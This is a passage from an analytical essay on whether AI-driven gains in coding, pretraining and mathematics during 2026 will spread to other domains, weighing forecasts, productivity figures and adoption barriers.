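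The amount of code people write is an even looser guide to productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as before, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this figure that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents more than double a researcher's total output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is a strong one, since human maintainers would have rejected many of the agents' patches.

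Amdahl's law applies to a fixed mix of work. If every study still needed the same amount of code, eight times the code would mean eight times as many studies, which nobody at Anthropic has suggested. More likely, people now write code they wouldn't have bothered with when it took more effort. A researcher who once checked an idea with a rough calculation may now have an agent build a full set of charts for it. Only some of this extra code will lead to better research.

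### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

A second set of figures appeared in November, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A model's loss is lower when it gives a higher probability to the text fragments that actually come next. OpenAI tests its models on a held-out sample of its own code. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. With natural logarithms, this means the models typically gave the right fragment a probability of 37% and 40%, respectively. The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47%.

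Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The factor of seven is so high largely because the loss fell so slowly before. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the loss fell by 0.08, about as much as the slow trend line shows for the entire period from 2022 to early 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that pretraining barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In between, OpenAI's models improved mainly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The loss started to fall again with GPT-5.3.

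In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation in which coding agents play hardly any role. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and used computing power it couldn't use before. The dates fit, since OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any alternative explanation should have to be more convincing.

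OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though it adds that AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. METR gave AI most of the credit at Anthropic. The two accounts don't contradict each other, because they concern different companies and measures, but the OpenAI figures only weakly support the claim that coding agents have already transformed AI research.

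The measurements also have problems. OpenAI changed the way it splits text into fragments after GPT-4, and Mowshowitz passes on the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own curve in December, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's test text is code, so the loss could fall a long way without the model knowing any more about, for example, a chemical plant.

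Pachocki's forecast is bolder than his account of the past. He thinks it is conceivable that an avalanche of advances, like the one that had just occurred in mathematics, will occur in pretraining as soon as 2027. He acknowledges that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but says researchers in the field have often overlooked simple ideas for years. The dependence on experiments may matter more than he allows. A computer can check a proof at once, whereas an idea for pretraining may look good in a small experiment and fail in a large one that takes weeks and a great deal of money.

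### When judgement becomes the limit

In the 100-day project, people spent 45 days on work that faster coding didn't speed up. The usual objection to the second step is that this work soon takes up most of the time. Agents write the code overnight, and then everyone waits for somebody to decide which of forty possible experiments to run on the company's largest computers.

Greenblatt argues that an AI system would need research judgement at least as good as that of the best human researchers to get more out of expensive experiments than they do. In April he thought this was several years away or more at the current rate. When he tried to automate small safety studies, agents could do pieces of work that would take a person between a day and a few weeks, but they showed poor judgement in their choices and mistook weak results for good ones. He often got around this by having them do the whole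 study far more thoroughly, which added a lot of low-value work.

As Greenblatt understands it, a lot of AI progress comes from fairly unexciting research that doesn't need brilliant ideas. If so, engineers with mediocre judgement who worked extremely fast would speed up progress considerably. He thought moderate improvements could make AI agents resemble such engineers. People would still supply ideas and some of the judgement, while the agents did months of project work by themselves.

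Whether an agent's coding speed can make up for poor judgement depends on what experiments cost. Suppose a company can afford 100 large training experiments a year. If a senior researcher's ideas work one time in five and an agent's one time in twenty, the researcher's choices produce 20 successes and the agent's produce five, however quickly the agent writes the code. If the experiments are small and almost free, the agent can run 1,000 of them and find 50 successes. Speed can therefore compensate when experiments are cheap and successes are easy to recognise, but it doesn't help when researchers have to wait for time on the largest computers.

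Which kinds of research are cheap and which are expensive can also change. Greenblatt imagines a deliberately absurd case in which agents do easily checked software work a trillion times faster and more cheaply than people but are no better at anything else. He thinks AI research would still speed up enormously, probably through a method nobody uses today, such as running vast numbers of tiny experiments. An estimate based on Amdahl's law would leave out this speedup because it is calculated from the old way of working.

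Judgement may improve too. Greenblatt suspects that it comes mainly from pretraining, except in subjects where a model has had a lot of reinforcement learning. He also suspects that pretraining had been advancing two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. He said 2026 might be an unusually fast year for pretraining, in which case the obstacle could shrink quickly. OpenAI's loss figures suggest he was right about pretraining. However, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found AI-designed evaluations to be of no use in November. This suggests that judgement had not caught up, although designing evaluations is only one kind of research.

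At Anthropic, METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data, experiments or ideas for better algorithms would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, since its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the details. If human judgement is already the main limit there, better coding agents should raise employees' reported productivity without speeding up model improvement much. Model improvement at well over double the pace would suggest that agents had begun to make some of the judgements themselves, or that researchers had found a way to need fewer of them.

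## How fast could AI progress spread from coding to other domains?

METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic concerns well-specified tasks. A billing department would benefit from it only if faster research leads to AI systems that can do billing. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, AI is further from human level in most fields outside software, but it seems to be improving rapidly there too. Progress could spread in four ways. Training on a wide enough range of tasks may produce skills that carry over to untrained tasks. Companies may build practice tasks and collect expert data for one field after another. Agents may learn each job by doing it. AI systems may also discover a better way for machines to learn, which would make everything else easier.

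### Broader training

Dario Amodei expects skill to carry over once training is broad enough. In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel raised an objection loosely based on the views of Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. The objection is that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and purpose-built practice environments to learn to use Excel or a web browser, since people learn Excel by using it. On this view, if companies have to train models in each such skill, they may be scaling up the wrong thing.

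Amodei answered that reinforcement learning is going through the same stages as pretraining did. OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction, and getting better at predicting that text did not help much with other text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web, and its skill began to generalise. Reinforcement learning, he said, started with mathematics contests, moved on to code, and is now expanding to many other tasks.

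Amodei granted that it remains unexplained why models train on trillions of words when people manage with far fewer. Someone who heard speech at 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day would take in about a billion words in 20 years, a thousandth of a trillion. He guesses that pretraining does part of what evolution did for people, since a brain starts with a lot of structure and a model starts with random numbers. He thinks the puzzle probably doesn't matter in practice.

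The comparison with GPT-2 is weaker than it sounds, because the web already supplied a broad range of text, while nobody has a comparable collection of the world's jobs with a reward attached to each. It is also unclear how much of GPT-2's breadth came from generalisation and how much from training data that covered many subjects. The web contains recipes, court rulings and football reports, so a model trained on all of it could handle all three without having learned one from another. If reinforcement learning also works mainly by covering many tasks, it will miss the same poorly documented trades that pretraining missed.

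Amodei also said that each tenfold increase in training time improves performance by about the same amount, and that Anthropic has found this across a wide variety of tasks. This is good evidence about the tasks used in training but weak evidence about other tasks. A company could check whether the gains extend further by leaving a whole profession out of the training and then testing the model on it. If any company has done this, it hasn't published the result.

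The steep rise in Remote Labor Index scores is the best public evidence for Amodei's view, although companies may have trained their models on similar projects. The poor quality of AI writing is evidence against it. In late November, *AI #196* reported the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and also called AI "remarkably bad" at writing. That is the opinion of one blogger, thezvi, but models have trained on more writing than anything else, so a lack of breadth in their training can't explain the weakness.

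### Practice tasks for one field at a time

Companies can also train each skill directly. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes AI companies as trying to build a set of skills into their models, and calls the approach "doomed" if AI that learns like a human is really close. There is evidently a market for this kind of training, since Labelbox, a sponsor of Patel's interview with Amodei, sells training tasks and access to a network of subject-matter experts.

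Patel objects to what the effort of building training environments implies, but the method could be inefficient and still work for a long time. Excel is the same program at every company, so one good set of practice tasks teaches a skill that can be used millions of times. The northern customer's payment terms matter to only one company, so nobody will build a training environment for them. The method suits skills that are common across an occupation, but details specific to one company will have to be learned some other way.

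It also needs tasks that an agent can repeat. In *Grant Sanderson*, a June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview with the mathematician behind the video channel 3Blue1Brown, Patel, the host, made a good argument on this point. AI had been slow to learn to use websites, even though it is easy to check whether an agent has bought the right thing on Amazon. Patel's explanation, which resembles Karpathy's conditions for practice, was that tasks have to be "grindable" as well as checkable. Amazon would block a program that went through the same checkout a thousand times at once. Copies of a coding environment all start in the same state, so if one attempt succeeds and another fails, the difference must come from what the agent did. By contrast, a new business or a day's trading never starts twice from the same point. Patel called his explanation a naive theory from somebody outside the companies.

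Suppose an agent is to learn how to word reminders to customers who pay late. With eight attempts at each of 1,000 situations, it would have to send 8,000 reminders. If the company has 200 customers and it takes two months to learn how each one reacted, the training lasts

$$\frac{8{,}000}{200} \times 2 \text{ months} = 80 \text{ months}$$

or nearly seven years. Even then the attempts wouldn't be comparable, because a customer who has already received one rude reminder will read the next one differently.

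Coding skill may remove part of this obstacle. Patel said that companies could build copies of websites for agents to practise on, but that this took a lot of labour. Agents that can rebuild a whole program by watching how it behaves, as they did in MirrorCode, should greatly reduce that labour. This is one of the more direct ways coding skill could spread to other computer work. However, a copy of a shop's website doesn't include the shop's customers, and simulated customers are only as realistic as the model used to simulate them.

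When work can't be checked automatically, a second model can judge it. In the same interview, Patel said the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this successfully by training one model to check proofs written in ordinary language and another to check the first model's judgments. He suspects that similar judges explain why coding agents now write cleaner code. Sanderson was less hopeful about essays. He said a model can probably tell a B essay from an A essay, but perhaps not an A essay from one that people would want to read, and it may even rate the duller one higher. Training against such a judge would improve bad writing, but would then stop helping or start to make good writing worse.

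Patel's other example was flashcards. The researcher Andy Matuschak and a collaborator tried many ways to get models to write good ones, including reinforcement learning on open models, and by Patel's account they did not succeed. He thinks this is because writing a good card depends on guessing what its reader will be thinking in three months. Writing a good letter to an angry customer also depends on guessing what the reader will think.

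### Learning on the job

In an essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel also described spending probably more than a hundred hours on small AI tools to tidy the show's transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. Although these tasks were short, self-contained and entirely text-based, the experience made him push back his forecasts for AI. A new human editor would also choose poor clips in the first week, but would improve with feedback by the second month.

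Amodei thinks that models already learn well from material in the current session, and that the only obstacle to much longer sessions is the practical problem of running them. He mentioned sessions of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. If the billing employee reads, writes and hears 20,000 words in a working day, that is about seven and a half weeks of the job. This would be enough for a useful start, but the agent would forget the first month-end invoices before it reached the third unless it kept notes. The rare-language experiments suggested that notes preserve facts better than skill.

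For poorly documented domains, learning on the job has a big advantage over other kinds of training because the missing knowledge is in the workplace. It doesn't require a collection of training tasks, and agents could start learning thousands of trades on the same day. They could also pool what they learned, which new employees at different companies can't do. But some of that knowledge, such as a company's pricing rules, is secret, and few companies would let an agent share it with a competitor.

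The pace of the work also limits how fast an agent can learn it. A company closes its books at month-end only twelve times a year, however fast the agent reads. An agent that learns from its mistakes has to make them on real customers, so companies have a reason to keep it away from the cases it most needs to learn from.

### A better learning method

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, distinguishes a superhuman AI researcher, which can take over AI research, from a "top-expert-dominating AI", which can automate all white-collar work. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the first leads quickly to the second, because a company would use its automated researchers to build better AI. In November 2026 the project's forecasters thought the superhuman researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that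 the more general system would exist before 2028. Before METR's report on Anthropic, Eli Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman researcher had been around 2030. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

Patel (2026) changed his mind in the same month. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030, plausibly as early as 2027.

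His main argument compares AI research with mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so working through a long list of random conjectures helps them little. AI companies mostly want to know whether a method makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they will use it without a theory of why it works. Persistence and wide reading should therefore help more in AI research than in mathematics. His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which appeared in 2017. Many researchers had already worked with attention, its central idea, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

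This is a fairly strong argument that AI can find better training methods. To extend that progress to every field, automated researchers would also have to recognise when a new method works. Andrej Karpathy built a small version of such a search, in which agents alter a training program and keep any change that makes it faster. Speed and pretraining loss are easy to measure. It is much harder to measure whether a new kind of model would be better at billing after a month in the billing department, and nobody can run ten thousand month-long trials to compare ten thousand ideas. The researchers would have to improve something they can measure and hope the gains carry over, which again raises Amodei's question about generalisation.

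It is reasonable to hope that AI systems could learn new domains from little experience, because human brains do. If a new method mastered fifty unfamiliar games, languages and software tools from as few examples as a person needs, it could probably also learn to do billing work. The billing department would still have to give the system access and answer its questions.

Present agents may also be poor at this kind of search. The Dwarkesh Podcast mentions that Eric Jang, who used agents to build a program that plays the board game Go, found them very good at running an experiment and following up on it but bad at abandoning dead ends. That was in the first half of 2026, and Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, expected it to change.

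### What mathematics shows

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 long-standing mathematical problems, about 9% of the roughly 4,000 it had given its agents. The agents used on average the equivalent of three hours' reasoning by OpenAI's public models, and mostly worked from a single prompt that told them to solve the problem even if it was listed as open. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 127 of the solutions came with code that guarantees their logic, and that OpenAI released no data on the problems its agents failed to solve. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the release covered 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics.

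*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis published by djbinder on LessWrong in December 2026, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That was more than had been resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures don't support the claim that AI is mainly good at counterexamples, which is sometimes used to play down its progress in mathematics. Nor do they support Patel's use of counterexamples to illustrate how that progress has leaned towards the parts of mathematics that are easiest to check. A single counterexample can disprove a conjecture, and a machine can look for one by trying enormous numbers of cases.

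But a list of open problems only measures how well AI answers questions that people have already asked. Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, without being able to do either. Both may be right. The limitation would matter more in work that is like choosing a problem than in work that is like solving a stated one.

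Sanderson doubts that a benchmark can ever measure how well AI chooses conjectures. OpenAI could announce that its model had disproved a famous conjecture, but announcing that the model had thought of a really good one would persuade nobody. If models do improve at this, he expects to notice it in how mathematicians talk about working with AI.

Patel raised the example of group theory, the study of symmetry, and Sanderson told its history. For centuries mathematicians had looked for a general formula to solve equations of the fifth degree. In the 18th century Joseph-Louis Lagrange began studying how certain expressions change when their variables swap places. He didn't solve the problem, and few people at the time thought it important. About fifty years later Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula exists, and the young Évariste Galois saw the more general idea behind the proof. The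 academy rejected Galois's papers, which were incomplete and hard to follow. Mathematicians took about a century to agree on the idea's value. A training system that rewarded ideas according to expert opinion at the time would not have rewarded Galois's work.

Five months before the proof, Sanderson also suggested that what an AI solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, would mean for other work depends on the kind of solution. One that connected two existing fields would suit a system that has read everything, and would be little evidence of whether AI could do office work. But if the solution required AI to build a large new theory, he would be surprised if AI that capable didn't spread into the rest of the economy.

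The proof came on 20 November from Claude and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that the proof passed several independent checks before a readable version existed. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. Mathematicians are only starting to understand it, so nobody can say with confidence which kind of solution it is, and Sanderson's test can't be applied yet.

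Sanderson points out that with Lean, a company could in principle leave a machine to extend mathematics unsupervised for ten years and know that everything it produced was correct, if not interesting. Very few other fields offer that assurance, and a company that left an agent in charge of its billing for ten years would not have it. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* proposes a scale from fields based on deduction to fields based on observation. Theoretical computer science is next to mathematics on this scale and has already had similar results. Physics is closer to the observation end, and its results are mixed. An OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens trying to find a realistic quantum theory of gravity and failed, but this is weak evidence that progress will be slower in physics, because physicists have been failing at the same problem for decades.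 The better reason to expect slower progress is that experiments have to decide between equally consistent theories.

Even in mathematics, most of a person's work may be no faster with AI. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) reports that AI often does in minutes what used to take hours, but raises dynomight's overall productivity by only about 50%. If the faster steps now took no time, a 50% gain would mean they used to take a third of the working time. The rest includes thinking of theorems worth proving and reorganising the argument until it is clear. dynomight adds that the 50% estimate assumes the old way of working, which probably won't last.

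Jacob Hilton argued in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* that AI could surpass humans at mathematics well before it automates most other work, and so far he looks right. Some mathematicians expect AI to close the remaining gap in their own subject soon. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, one of the best-known sceptics about AI in mathematical research, has conceded a major bet on the subject. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* quotes him as saying that models can't yet do certain kinds of high-quality research, but that he expects them to before too long.

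For fields without quick checks, the most useful lesson from mathematics is how fast AI improved at it. In 2024 models could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition, by Patel's account, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. AI performance in a field can apparently go from very poor to superhuman in about two years once the training works. But mathematics had nearly every advantage, so its progress doesn't settle whether the training will work in other fields.

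### Checking a sceptical forecast from 2025

In *A Bear Case*, published on LessWrong in March 2025, Thane Ruthenis argued that language models would not lead to AGI and made an unusual number of definite predictions.

| Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Larger pretraining runs will bring only subtle improvements | Right for about a year, then wrong: OpenAI's pretraining loss fell quickly from early 2026 |
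| Reinforcement learning will not spread meaningfully beyond easily checked work | Mixed: scores on freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, but writing and judgement lag |
| Models will fail when moved outside the tasks they trained on | Mostly wrong: agents coped with rare languages and games without instructions |
| Software agents break down once a program gets complex enough | Wrong for projects like the Bun port |
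| Longer reasoning will probably not lead to mathematics being solved | Much too pessimistic, though most of OpenAI's 4,000 problems remain open |
| Reports of AI making discoveries by itself will prove misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong in mathematics |
| Models will be very good at some tasks and bad at similar ones | Right |
| In the 2030s language models will still be tools, and not AGI | Too early to tell |

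Ruthenis's best point was that models seemed to have everything they needed except the ability to recognise their own good ideas, a problem that had looked easy to fix since GPT-3.5 but never was. The evidence still supports this, since METR and Anthropic continue to report weak judgement in the best models.

The prediction about discoveries failed. Ruthenis had found that in earlier reports, scientists chose a problem they knew to be easy, then picked the right answer out of the many that the AI produced. People chose the problems in October too, and because OpenAI has said nothing about the failures, it is fair to suspect the same kind of selection. But for the solutions with checked proofs, it doesn't matter who picked them out, because a proof is correct however many failed attempts came before it. In a field without proofs, the criticism would still be strong.

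Ruthenis also wrote that if mathematics were solved, the consequences would be hard to estimate and might invalidate the post's other predictions. Solving a third of the most-discussed problems in six months falls short of that, but it is far more than the post expected, and its last prediction now needs a new argument to support it. Ruthenis had expected rival views to become less credible by the end of 2025, but they have mostly become more credible since then.

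Ruthenis, a sceptic, and Patel, an optimist, both expect AI progress to spread very fast once the right methods exist. Ruthenis thought that somebody would eventually find a different approach to AI, perhaps only a slight change to the present one, and that by default everyone would be dead within a year of that. The post allowed 5 to 15 years for this. The two disagree about whether present systems can find those methods, and the evidence has shifted towards Patel's view since the spring.

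### Ability and adoption

Ege Erdil, a researcher who studies the economics of AI, has long expected slower progress. In an earlier interview, Patel asked him why full automation of remote work would take another 30 years, and Erdil answered that people just extrapolate from fast recent progress. By 27 November 2026, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by Patel, his median estimate for full automation was 2040. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

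Patel and Erdil disagree less than their dates of 2030 and 2040 suggest. Patel's date is for AI that could do the work as well as the best people, while Erdil's is for full automation, which also requires employers to hand the work over. The 20% figure is easier to compare with the other forecasts because it concerns what AI can do. The AI Futures Project gives at least a 35% chance of something similar a year earlier, so the forecasters also disagree about AI's abilities.

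In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on what AI can do. These claims about ability and adoption are independent. If the chasm closed next year, they could still expect hospitals and tax offices to take a long time to reorganise.

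The gap between checkable and open-ended work can also grow while AI improves quickly at both. Suppose the length of task that agents can complete doubles every three months for checkable work and every six months for open-ended work. After a year, it would have grown sixteenfold for checkable work and fourfold for open-ended work. The ratio between them would be four times as large as before, but people doing open-ended work would still have noticed a large improvement.

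In his essay on the podcast's tools, Patel rejected the idea that large companies hold back from AI because their managers are stodgy, and blamed the models' limitations instead. Employers with no reluctance to use AI offer a test of this claim. The leading models fell short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee, and since few organisations are keener on AI, the limit there was ability. By contrast, Claude led more than 26% of AI research and development work at Anthropic by August, up from under 1% in February, according to company figures cited by Patel. Where the models are able and the employer is willing, adoption can apparently happen within months.

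Most employers are less willing than Anthropic to adopt AI agents, often for good reasons. A company with an agent that can handle its invoices may still wait a year for an audit, a new contract with its software supplier, or the billing employee's retirement. Better models would do little to shorten that wait. The longer reviews that Chen and Stratton found in firms with coding agents are harder to classify as slow adoption, because people review the code to catch mistakes that agents still make. Better agents would probably shorten those reviews. Other delays come from neither slow adoption nor the limits of the models. For example, a new roof coating has to be tested over multiple winters, no matter who designed it or how eager builders are to use it.

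The two kinds of delay can also prolong each other. A company will reasonably refuse to put an agent in charge of billing until the agent understands the work. But if most of that knowledge exists only in billing departments, the agent can't acquire it while it is kept out of them. Letting the agent work beside a billing employee for a few months, with no power to send anything, would solve this problem, provided that the agent can learn from the experience.
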